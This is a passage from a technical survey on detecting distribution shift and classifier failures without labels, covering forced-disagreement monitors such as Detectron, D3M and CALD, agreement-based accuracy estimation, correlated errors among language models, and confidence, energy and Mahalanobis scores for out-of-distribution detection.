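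The second loss weights each input by $1/(n+1)$. If each correct training example counts for one point and each contradiction for $1/(n+1)$, contradicting the whole batch earns less than one point, so fitting the training data takes priority.

After the first model, Ginsberg and colleagues train a second to contradict $f$ only on the inputs where the first did not, and they continue this way for up to five models. The score is the share of inputs in the batch on which at least one model contradicts $f$. Networks are flexible enough to contradict $f$ on some familiar inputs too, so the researchers repeat the procedure on 100 familiar batches of the same size. They flag the new batch if its score exceeds 95% of the familiar batches' scores, which sets the false-alarm rate at about 5%.

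How well disagreement separates unfamiliar batches from familiar ones depends on the length of training. In a trial with 100 images, the gap between the two was widest after about 50 training steps. With much longer training, the models contradicted $f$ on nearly every image in both kinds of batch. The sign of an unfamiliar batch is therefore how soon the models contradict $f$.

Their theorem "Disagreement implies covariate shift" concerns a simpler test, in which $g$ is already trained and one counts its disagreements with $f$ on $n$ further inputs from each source. If the sources are the same, the two counts have the same distribution, so the probability that the new source has the higher count is half the probability that they are not tied. A tie is least likely when $f$ and $g$ disagree on half of all inputs. The new source therefore has the higher count with a probability of at most

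$$\tfrac12\left(1-4^{-n}\tbinom{2n}{n}\right),$$

or 41% for $n=10$. If the true probability is higher, the source must have changed. This version needs inputs that $g$ did not train on, which would mean splitting an already small batch. Detectron instead trains and scores on the whole batch, and relies on the comparison with familiar batches to control false alarms.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three changes in data source: Recht and colleagues' new CIFAR-10 test images, tissue slides from different hospitals (Camelyon17), and heart patients' records from different health systems. Classifiers lost accuracy in all three. The table shows the share of 100 shifted batches that each method flagged, for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs.

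| Method and score | New CIFAR-10 images | Tissue slides | Heart patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, share contradicted | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% | 24%, 57%, 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35%, 56%, 92% | 97%, 100%, 100% | 45%, 88%, 100% |
| Deep ensemble, disagreement | 23%, 40%, 74% | 10%, 11%, 13% | 2%, 0%, 32% |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 33%, 52%, 68% | 14%, 26%, 82% | 13%, 32%, 64% |

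The difference between Detectron and an ordinary ensemble is largest for the slides. With 50 slides, disagreement within the ensemble flagged 13% of the shifted batches, not far above the false-alarm rate of 5%. The networks presumably made similar predictions on the new slides, although the training data also allowed other predictions. The comparison for heart patients is less direct, because Detectron used decision trees there and the ensemble used neural networks.

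Contradictions also helped locate errors. As the researchers added models, the original classifier was right about a larger share of the images that no model had yet contradicted, so the images contradicted early on tended to be ones it had misclassified.

An alarm can also lead to harm. Ginsberg and colleagues report that Detectron quickly raised an alarm when a model trained on photographs of light-skinned celebrities was given photographs of people with darker skin. They warn that if a hospital declines to use a model because of such an alarm, its patients may receive worse care than patients elsewhere. They also warn that detection does not excuse failing to collect more diverse data.

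### Does contradiction mean harm?

Suppose a classifier makes more errors on inputs from a new source, although the correct label for each input has not changed. A model that follows the correct labelling rule would do well on familiar inputs and contradict the classifier more often on new ones. A harmful shift therefore makes contradiction possible if the new models can represent the correct rule, although training still has to find such a model.

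A model can disagree with a classifier even where the classifier is correct. If the training data contains only bright dogs and dark cats, a classifier that happens to rely on shape will label dark dogs correctly, but a new model that relies on brightness will label every one of them a cat. This disagreement shows that the training data did not settle how to label dark dogs.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a condition meant to show when disagreement implies harm. Let $\varepsilon$ bound the error on familiar inputs, and let $\kappa$ bound the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event. The condition is that the disagreement rate between the classifier and a second accurate model rises by at least $2(\kappa+\varepsilon)$. But "the two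 models disagree" is an event, so its probability can rise by at most $\kappa$. The condition can therefore never hold when the distribution has changed, and the link from disagreement to harm has to be established by experiments.

### Samples instead of retraining

Detectron needs the original training data and a new round of training for every batch. This is a problem if privacy rules forbid keeping patient records alongside the model, or if the model runs on a small device. Nguyen and colleagues designed D3M, a three-step monitor that needs neither the original data nor a new round of training for each batch.

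*Train.* The builders train a network whose last layer gives, for each input $x$, a Gaussian distribution $q(z\mid x)$ over the class scores $z$ instead of a single set of scores. Training maximises

$$E_{z\sim q(z\mid x)}\left[\log \mathrm{softmax}(z)_y\right]-\mathrm{KL}\left[q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right].$$

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, so the first term rewards a high probability for the correct label $y$. The second term penalises distributions that diverge from a standard Gaussian $p(z)$. The classifier predicts the class with the highest average probability.

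To calibrate the method, the builders draw a batch of $m$ familiar inputs that they held out of training. For each input, they sample class scores from its Gaussian, convert them to probabilities and draw a label from those probabilities. They repeat this to get $K$ sets of labels and compute how often each set differs from the classifier's answers. The batch's disagreement score is the highest of these $K$ rates. For example, if three sets of labels for ten images differ from the classifier's answers on one, none and three images, the score is 30%. The builders repeat the procedure on many familiar batches to get a reference list of scores.

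In deployment, the monitor computes the same score for $m$ new inputs and raises an alarm if the score is among the highest 10% of the reference list, or another share the builders chose. At this stage, it needs no labels, training data or further training.

Only the last layer varies in D3M, so without the random draw of labels, nearly all the samples would agree with the classifier. In Detectron, each set of labels comes from one alternative classifier, but D3M draws a label for each input separately. Its score mainly reflects how uncertain the network is about each input. If the network confidently applies the brightness rule to dark dogs, D3M will probably miss the problem that Detectron can expose.

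With batches of 50, D3M flagged 74% of batches of new CIFAR-10 images, 99% of batches of tissue slides and 69% of batches of heart patients. With batches of ten, it flagged 40%, 89% and 38%. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as comparable to the best earlier methods, but the comparison favours D3M. They allowed it a false-alarm rate of 10%, while their figures for the earlier methods match those that Ginsberg and colleagues measured at 5%. D3M's results also varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50 heart patients.

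Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether D3M raises few alarms when a change in the data hardly affects a model's performance. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then applied it to records from later half-years. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. They also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to data with increasing numbers of patients from other age groups. Its performance clearly fell, and D3M flagged the change.

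### A monitor for models of tables

TabPFN and TabICL are tabular foundation models. They receive a new table's labelled rows as context, together with its unlabelled rows, and predict the missing labels without any further training, so there is no second training run to compare with. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) adapts forced disagreement to such models with a monitor called CALD.

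CALD keeps the context fixed and trains the decoder, the last part of the network, for 50 steps. This trains the decoder to predict the correct labels of some familiar rows, called the anchor, and to contradict the model's own earlier predictions for a new batch. The score is the final loss on the anchor. If the new rows are familiar, the changes needed to contradict the earlier predictions also damage the predictions for the anchor, so the anchor loss stays high. If the new rows are unfamiliar, the two aims interfere less and the anchor loss falls. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the loss is unusually *low* compared with 50 familiar batches.

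With an alarm level of 5% and 50 familiar batches, the false-alarm rate is at most $5\%+1/51$, or about 7%, if the builders choose all settings in advance. This guarantee does not cover the main results of Nguyen and colleagues, who chose the learning rate with the help of data they knew to be shifted. They report that a fixed learning rate gave similar detection on average.

Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 128 rows from 14 datasets and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. With TabICL, CALD flagged at least 99% of the batches for six of the seven harmful shifts, and 71% for the heart patients. With TabPFN, CALD flagged at least 99% for four of the seven, but only 19% of the batches of tissue slides. They suspect that TabPFN's smaller decoder is the reason.

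CALD with TabICL had more difficulty with the seven harmless shifts. It raised an alarm for every batch of diabetes patients' records, even though accuracy was 2.3 points higher on the new data than on the old. It did the same for a set of bank customers, where accuracy had fallen by 4.4 points, just below the limit for a harmful shift. In four of the seven cases, it correctly raised no alarm for at least 76% of the batches. It still balanced detecting harmful shifts against avoiding false alarms better than the 15 other methods tested. One standard test for changes of distribution flagged every batch in five of the harmless shifts.

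Nguyen and colleagues explain why some of these alarms are hard to avoid. A classifier's accuracy falls only if more inputs come from the region where it makes mistakes. CALD's score also changes when inputs move within the region where the classifier is right, and CALD has no labels for finding that region's boundary. Their theorem about the anchor loss covers only severe shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets where they checked it. But when they measured the interference between the two aims directly, it was weaker on unfamiliar rows in nine of the ten datasets, as their explanation predicts.

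Krishnan is an author of the Detectron, D3M and CALD papers, so most of this evidence for provoked disagreement comes from closely connected researchers.

### From a disagreement rate to an error rate

An alarm signals only that something has changed, but the builders may want to know how many errors to expect. If two networks each have an error rate of $e$, their disagreement rate can be anywhere between 0 and $2e$. In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal reported that this rate is often almost exactly $e$ for networks trained on separate samples from the same source. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), by Jiang and colleagues, extends this finding to networks that share a training set but differ in the randomness of their training.

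Their explanation is calibration. Let $p_c(x)$ be the share of training runs that produce a network which gives $x$ the label $c$. Two networks from independent runs disagree on $x$ with probability $1-\sum_c p_c(x)^2$. A single network is wrong with probability $1-p_y(x)$, where $y$ is the correct label. The ensemble is calibrated if, among the inputs that a share $p$ of the networks labels $c$, a share $p$ really belongs to class $c$. Then

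$$E[p_y(x)]=E\left[\sum_c p_c(x)\,\mathbf 1\{y=c\}\right]=E\left[\sum_c p_c(x)^2\right],$$

and the average error rate equals the average disagreement rate. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that this holds for any learning method with a random element and for any distribution of inputs, as long as the ensemble is calibrated on that distribution.

Suppose that for each image in some group, 80% of the networks predict "dog" and 20% predict "cat". Two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability $2\times0.8\times0.2$, or 32%. If the predictions are calibrated, 80% of the images are dogs, and the error rate is $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8$, which is also 32%. If only half of the images are dogs, the error rate is 50%, but the disagreement rate is still 32%.

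The builders have labels for familiar inputs, so they need this estimate mainly for new sources, where they do not know whether the ensemble is calibrated. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when the estimate matters most. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, which the method was meant to avoid.

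### Estimating accuracy from many models

Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on their new test images rose predictably with accuracy on the old ones. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports a similar pattern for agreement between networks. If we plot the agreement of many pairs of networks on a new source against their agreement on the old one, the points often lie on a straight line. When they do, the networks' accuracies, plotted the same way, tend to lie on a line with nearly the same slope and intercept.

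The agreement line requires no labels from the new source, so it can stand in for the accuracy line. Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of old images and 80% of new ones, and another pair on 95% and 90%. The line through these points is

$$\text{new}=2\times\text{old}-100\%.$$

A network with 97% held-out accuracy should then have about 94% accuracy on the new source. With more pairs, the builders can also check whether the points lie on a line before they trust the estimate. *Agreement-on-the-Line* does not claim that the pattern is universal.

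Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the agreement method much more widely in *ODP-Bench*. They compared ten ways of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets with shifted inputs. For each dataset, they computed the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy, which is 1 if the method puts all the models in the right order. They called a method effective if this correlation exceeded 0.7. The agreement method was effective on 20 datasets, the most of any method, although a simple method based on confidence was effective on 19.

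It did very well on images with artificial damage such as blur, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 on three of the four collections. The correlation was −0.64 on the tissue slides of Camelyon17, so the models predicted to be best tended to be among the worst, and −0.53 on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays where the test images showed ill women, a group on which models tend to do badly.

Both tasks have only two classes, so two models that both misclassify an image always agree on its label. If two models have the same accuracy $a$ and err independently, they agree with probability $a^2+(1-a)^2$, which is 50% when $a = 0.5$ but 68% when $a = 0.2$. On a group that most models get wrong, greater agreement can therefore mean lower accuracy, which may explain some of the failures.

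The method also did poorly on waterbirds photographed on land (0.47) and blond men (0.16). In the training data, most waterbirds were on water and most blond people were women. Yu and colleagues suggest that models rely on such associations and are wrong with high confidence when the associations don't hold. They then tested models on each category of a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, which had no such strong association. The correlations for agreement there were between 0.68 and 0.92.

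They also found that agreement can rank models well when calibration fails. On microscope images of cells from new experimental batches, the models were much worse calibrated than on artistic pictures of everyday objects, yet the rank correlation was higher (0.979 against 0.926). This helps with choosing the best of many models for a new source, but not much with deciding whether a particular model is still good enough, because the ranking would be the same if every estimate were 20 percentage points too high.

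### Models that make the same mistake

All these estimates are too optimistic when models make the same mistakes. Large language models are likely to do so because many of them learn from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. The study covered several hundred models on one collection of questions and 71 on another.

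Two Llama models from Meta gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both erred, which is easy to explain because one was apparently built on the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed in 99.87% of such cases. Both were wrong on about 22% of all questions. A detector that compared these two models would have caught only about one in 770 of their shared failures.

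More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. Someone who picks the two best models to limit false alarms may therefore get a pair whose remaining mistakes are especially hard to detect by comparison.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a test of legal knowledge. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

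The vote was wrong on 15.7% of the questions, but all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6%, so in about 90% of the vote's errors at least one model had the correct answer. Treating any disagreement as a warning would have caught those errors. It would probably also have raised many false alarms, because among 15 models of varying quality there is often one that gets an easy question wrong.

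## What do a classifier's confidence and internal features reveal?

Comparing models takes at least two of them, but a single classifier already computes numbers that a detector can use. A neural network first turns an image $x$ into a list of features $z(x)$, the outputs of its second-to-last layer. The last layer turns these into one number per class, the logit $f_c(x)$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

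$$p_c(x)=\frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

The classifier's confidence is the highest of these probabilities, which researchers call the maximum softmax probability. The simplest score is 1 minus the confidence.

### Why confidence is informative on familiar inputs

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y(x)$, where $y$ is the correct label. Suppose some pet photographs are so blurred that nobody can tell cats from dogs, and 70% of them show dogs. If the classifier gives each of them a "dog" probability of $p$, its average loss is

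$$-0.7\log p-0.3\log(1-p).$$

This is smallest at $p=0.7$, where it equals 0.61, and rises to 1.39 at $p=0.99$. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the classifier's confidence to match how often it is right. If this match holds for new photographs from the same website, low confidence marks the ones the classifier is likely to get wrong. But the loss contains no term for images from other sources, so the classifier's confidence on those is a by-product of what it learned about pets.

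Networks are often too confident even on familiar images. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a CIFAR-10 network averaged 80% confidence on the test images it got wrong. But it was usually more confident on the images it got right, so confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.93. The network also averaged 72% confidence on unfamiliar photographs of scenes such as rooms and landscapes, yet the AUROC for detecting them was 0.95. Only the ranking matters for detection, because a detector's builders set its threshold on held-out familiar images.

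### Two scores that use more of the network

The softmax function discards information. Logits of 10 and 4 give a confidence of 99.75%, and so do logits of 3 and −3, because only the difference between them matters. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level of the logits, the energy:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_c e^{f_c(x)}.$$

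The two pairs of logits have energies of −10.0 and −3.0, and the higher energy counts as the sign of unfamiliarity. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10. The network's confidence was 1.00 on a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

With thresholds that flagged 5% of familiar images, the energy score missed an average of 33.0% of unfamiliar images across six collections, compared with 51.0% for confidence. The average AUROC was only slightly higher for energy (0.919 against 0.909), and on two collections it was lower.

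Liu and colleagues argue that energy is lower where the training data are denser, because training tends to lower the energy of the images it uses. But this link is loose, because adding the same number to every logit of an image changes its energy without changing its loss. A well-trained classifier can therefore have almost any pattern of energies.

A third score uses the features directly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class over the training images, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features vary within the classes. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

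$$\min_c\,(z(x)-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z(x)-\mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ measures each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. A deviation in a feature that hardly varies within a class therefore counts for more than an equal deviation in a feature that varies a lot.

A toy classifier with two features shows how the scores differ. Cats have average features (−2, 0) and dogs (2, 0). Within each class, the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second 0.25. The "dog" logit is twice the first feature and the "cat" logit is the negative of the "dog" logit, so the classifier ignores the second feature.

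| Image | Features | Confidence | Energy | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | (2, 0) | 99.97% | −4.0 | 0 |
| Blurred pet | (0, 0) | 50% | −0.7 | 4 |
| X-ray of a dog | (2, 3) | 99.97% | −4.0 | 36 |
| Image with an extreme first feature | (20, 0) | over 99.99% | −40 | 324 |
| Aeroplane with dog-like features | (2, 0) | 99.97% | −4.0 | 0 |

Confidence and energy single out the blurred pet, which is familiar. The Mahalanobis distance singles out the X-ray and the image with the extreme feature. None of the scores can detect the aeroplane.

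Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images of house numbers. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, confidence detected 32.5% of these images, and the Mahalanobis distance in the network's last features detected 54.5%. Detection rose to 96.4% when they combined distances from several layers and slightly altered each image to reduce its distance before measuring it. The earlier layers helped because they retain details that the last features have lost.

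### Confidence can grow with distance from the data

In the toy example, the classifier is most confident about the image farthest from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this happens in ReLU networks, a very common class. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and linear steps divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input.

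Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. The inputs $\alpha x$ move outwards along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot return to a region it has left, and because there are finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one. There, the logit of class $c$ is $\alpha\,v_c\cdot x+a_c$, with fixed $v_c$ and $a_c$. Let $k$ be the class with the largest $v_c\cdot x$. The probability of class $k$ is

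$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{c\neq k}e^{\alpha (v_c-v_k)\cdot x\,+\,a_c-a_k}}.$$

Every $(v_c-v_k)\cdot x$ in the sum is negative, so each term shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the confidence approaches 100%. The proof assumes only that no two classes share the same $v_c$ in a region, and it covers almost every direction $x$. If the winning logit rises along the line, the energy also falls without limit, so the input looks more and more familiar by its energy score.

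Pixel values have a limited range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until the confidence reached 99.9%. For a CIFAR-10 network, the median scaling factor was 8.1. After they clipped the pixel values to the permitted range, the network's confidence still exceeded 95% on 99.9% of these images.

Confidence was lower on ordinary unfamiliar images, but not by much. The same network had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test images, 80.0% on house numbers and 82.5% on unscaled noise. If it were completely uncertain between the ten classes, its confidence would be 10%.

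One remedy is to train the network to be uncertain about noise. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training, searched near each one for the alteration that produced the highest confidence, and penalised the network's confidence on the altered image. Its average confidence fell to 10% on noise and 26.3% on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on familiar images. But it stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100, whose images of everyday objects and animals resemble the CIFAR-10 training images but belong to new classes, and these were no easier to detect than before.

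The architecture can also prevent high confidence far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each training example contributes less to the logits the farther the input is from it. When an input is far from all the examples, the logits are nearly equal, so the classifier assigns every class about the same probability. Hein and colleagues considered obtaining a similar guarantee for modern neural networks an important open problem.

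### Training discards features that would reveal the aeroplane

A classifier's confidence is unreliable on inputs far from its training data, but the aeroplane with dog-like features is a different problem, because its scores look like those of an ordinary dog. Li and colleagues argue that such failures are inherent in any detector that relies on a classifier trained only on familiar classes. A feature-based score measures whether the features are unusual, and a confidence-based score measures whether the choice between the known labels is uncertain, but neither measures whether the image came from another source.

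Their network for aeroplanes, cats and trucks was about 95% accurate on those three classes. Separating cats from vehicles doesn't require the features that separate cats from dogs, and the network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, so the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537 on dogs. A small network they trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence, about the same as for real trucks.

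Li and colleagues tested whether the features lack the information needed to detect unfamiliar images or the scores fail to use it. They trained a simple linear classifier to tell familiar from unfamiliar images by their features, using four networks trained on ImageNet and three collections of unfamiliar images. A real detector could not be trained this way, because it would need examples of the unfamiliar images in advance. On the harder collections, even this "oracle" could not separate the two groups cleanly. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method, but their test shows only that no linear rule they found can remove it. A more flexible oracle might do better.

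The Mahalanobis distance did much worse than the oracle, mostly because it includes features that don't help distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Suppose one feature of an unfamiliar image lies three standard deviations from its usual value, and all other features vary normally. The squared distance rises by 9 on average. With only that one feature, familiar images have an average squared distance of 1 with a standard deviation of 1.4, so a rise of 9 is easy to notice. With 512 independent Gaussian features, the average is 512 and the standard deviation is 32, so the same rise is well within the normal variation.

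When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that worked best for a particular collection of unfamiliar images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations differed between collections. Those that worked best on ImageNet-OOD, which contains images from classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000, made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. A classifier's builders therefore cannot choose the right features without knowing what kind of unfamiliar image to expect.

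A more accurate description of the familiar features does not solve this. Suppose familiar inputs are single numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar ones have mean 2 and variance 1. The numbers −2 and 2 are equally probable under the familiar distribution, so a likelihood score based on it is the same for both. But 2 is about 7 times as probable under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one, while −2 is only about 1/400 as probable. The right decision depends on both distributions, and the training data come from only one. Using ImageNet features, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike. The fit to familiar images got worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

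Confidence-based scores flag familiar images whose labels are unclear and miss unfamiliar images that the classifier labels confidently. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, so they have more than one reasonable label. Classifiers were much less certain about these photographs, and the AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. Networks were as confident on striped textures as on familiar images, and detection was close to chance. Across 14 networks and three collections, a confidence threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images missed 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

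The problem also arises with text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate on familiar test pairs. When Li and colleagues gave it pairs from a collection based on image captions, a confidence threshold with the same false-alarm rate failed to flag about 96% of them as unfamiliar. But the task was the same, and they did not report the model's accuracy on the new pairs, so many of its confident answers may have been right.

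### Larger models, uncertain weights and added outliers

Larger networks trained on more varied data learn more features, including some that happen to reveal new classes. On ImageNet-OOD, detection by confidence missed 77.4% of unfamiliar images with ResNet-50, a standard network, and 56.2% with DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large one pre-trained on images from the internet. Even with the larger network, the linear oracle's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect. Li and colleagues conclude that increasing scale brings slow improvement and does not remove the basic problem. They also tried combining confidence with feature distance, which helped on textures but not consistently elsewhere.

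They object that an ensemble's models disagree less as the training set grows, because fewer different models fit the data. With unlimited data the disagreement would vanish, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist. To test this, they took fixed features from an ImageNet network and estimated a probability distribution over only the last layer's weights, for three classes. As the training set grew, the distribution narrowed and detection got worse, until it was about as poor as with a single set of weights.

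This did not test separately trained networks, which can also differ in their features. The argument also assumes that enough familiar data will determine the model. But if the training photographs show only bright dogs and dark cats, adding more of them will never determine the label of a dark dog, so models can continue to disagree about it. More familiar data therefore remove an ensemble's signal when they determine the parameters, but not when they leave a relevant choice open.

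Another approach is to show the network unfamiliar images during training. Outlier exposure adds a second loss that trains the network to give all classes equal probability on a set of outliers. Liu and colleagues applied a similar method to the energy score, using a huge, varied collection of small web images as outliers. This cut the average share of unfamiliar images that the score missed from 33.0% to 3.3%. The six test collections differed from the training outliers, so the improvement carried over to new data.

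*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* clarifies what such a detector learns.

The 2022 paper proves that the best possible solution of the energy-based training objective is equivalent to a classifier that separates the familiar training images from the chosen outliers. The method's success therefore depends on how well those outliers represent the unfamiliar images that arrive later.

Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about unusual images, improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most image collections with new classes. It did not improve detection of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers they used. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images whose appearance had changed but whose labels were still among the ten classes, as a cartoon cat's would be.

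Adding a "something else" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The network put bottles and cans in that class, since they resemble cups, but did not reliably put hamsters and mice there, which are closer to porcupines.

### When the aim is to catch errors

If an alarm is meant to prevent mistakes, uncertainty about the label may be the right thing to measure. Flagging a blurred pet photograph counts as a false alarm for an OOD detector, but the classifier is likely to misclassify the photograph, so a person should probably look at it.

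Like Guérin and colleagues, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) favours measuring failure detection directly, with tests that go beyond new classes. It describes four separate fields with this aim, each with its own measures and baselines.

How well a classifier's confidence detects its errors can be a misleading guide to how well it detects unfamiliar inputs, and vice versa. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a program on newspaper text to label each word as a noun, verb and so on. Its confidence separated right from wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.96, but separated newspaper text from blogs with an AUROC of only 0.61. For a program that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the AUROC was lower for finding errors (0.82) than for detecting reviews of other products (0.95).

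This reply answers only half of the criticism. It justifies flagging ambiguous images from familiar classes, but it does not excuse missing images from new classes, because the classifier mislabels all of them. If an ImageNet classifier confidently names an object in a picture of plain stripes, the detector has failed by either standard. Catching errors still requires a score that rises on new classes, and the 66.5% that confidence missed in Li and colleagues' tests consisted largely of images from new classes.

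Confidence is therefore most useful when errors come mainly from hard but familiar inputs. Recognising the aeroplane with dog-like features as unfamiliar requires something else, such as a network with a wider range of features.

### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

If better features improve both classification and detection, builders could choose a detector by its accuracy on familiar inputs, which they can measure. *Open-Set Recognition*, the 2021 study that found a strong correlation between classification accuracy and detection performance, also tested whether raising accuracy improves detection. The study improved the training of a classifier and used its highest logit as the detection score. As accuracy on the known classes rose, this simple detector came to match or beat the best results on several benchmarks. The previous best method also improved with better training,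 but then hardly outperformed the simple detector.

Li and colleagues compared 54 models trained on ImageNet and found a nearly linear relation between accuracy and the AUROC of confidence among models of low or medium accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, models with similar accuracy differed more in how well they detected ImageNet-OOD images, and the pre-training data mattered more. Models pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images, had a much higher AUROC than other models with about the same accuracy. This advantage is partly unfair, since the images were not entirely new to these models.

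Garg and Wang, in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection through the Lens of Model Generalization*, go further and use generalisation on familiar data to choose a detector's settings. They hold that a classifier can detect unfamiliar images if it has learned any consistent way of sorting the familiar ones, even without human labels. They first tested this by training networks on handwritten digits with three kinds of label and using pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images. They scored each image by its feature norm, which measures how strongly the network's internal features respond to it, and treated a weak response as a sign that the image was unfamiliar.

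| Labels used in training | Test accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.7% | 0.843 |
| Groups of similar images found by a computer | 94.2% | 0.932 |
| Correct digits | 99.5% | 0.974 |

Detection improved with generalisation, as they predicted. But the network trained on random labels still reached 0.843 without learning anything it could apply to new digits. Much of its ability to detect clothing must have come from something else, perhaps the obvious visual difference between clothes and digits. Three networks tested on one easy pair of collections are also weak evidence for a general rule.

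Their full method needs no human labels. A network first learns features by producing similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. A clustering algorithm then sorts the training images into $K$ groups by these features, and a second network learns to predict each image's group. Garg and Wang suggest using the gap between training and test accuracy to guide the choice of $K$, taking a small gap as a sign of good generalisation.

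On CIFAR-10, the smallest gap (2.9 percentage points) occurred with 20 groups, which also gave the best AUROC, 0.954. On CIFAR-100, it occurred with 100 groups, where the AUROC was 0.857, just below the best value of 0.862 with 200 groups. Test accuracy alone would have been a bad guide, because on CIFAR-100 it was highest (88.7%) with 10 groups, where the AUROC was only 0.745. Sorting images into 10 groups is easier than sorting them into 200, but requires fewer distinctions. Garg and Wang acknowledge that the gap alone cannot identify the best number of groups and that they have no formal theory of why generalisation should improve detection.

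On CIFAR-10, the network trained on 20 computer-made groups detected unfamiliar images better than one trained on the ten correct labels, with an AUROC of 0.954 against 0.938. The clustering had, for example, divided birds into whole bodies and heads. A network has to keep more features to make these finer distinctions, and the extra features may help it recognise an unfamiliar image. But the correct labels tended to work better on unfamiliar images that closely resembled the familiar ones.

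### Accurate classifiers trained on one kind of image

A classifier can also become accurate by discarding the features that would reveal a shift. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) studies networks trained on a single domain, such as microscope images of tissue or satellite photographs. If every training image shows stained tissue, the features that distinguish tissue from everything else do not help to tell one tissue type from another, so training does nothing to preserve them. Yang and colleagues call the resulting loss domain-sensitivity collapse.

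A linear model shows the mechanism. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let each input be $x=ya+s$, where the direction $a$ carries the label and $s$ is variation unrelated to it. The network computes features $Ax$, and training penalises large entries in the matrix $A$. Any part of $A$ that responds to directions at right angles to $a$ adds to the penalty without improving the classification, so training removes it. If an unfamiliar input differs from a familiar one by a shift $\delta$ at right angles to $a$, the difference between their features is

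$$A(x+\delta)-Ax=A\delta=0.$$

Any score computed from these features is then the same for both inputs, however large the shift. Real networks are nonlinear and do not remove such directions completely, but they can come close to doing so.

Yang and colleagues measure the collapse by the effective rank of the features,

$$r=\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\log q_i\Big),$$

where $q_i$ is the share of the features' total variance that lies in the $i$-th principal direction. If the variance is spread equally over five directions and is zero elsewhere, $r$ is 5. They trained ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, on eight single-domain collections. In six of them, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, so the network used very few independent directions. In the other two, photographs of rocks and of waste, images within a class varied a lot and the effective rank stayed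 much higher.

They then measured how many familiar images each detector wrongly flagged when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The table shows averages over the eight collections. DINOv2 here is a small version of the network mentioned above, already trained on a wide variety of images.

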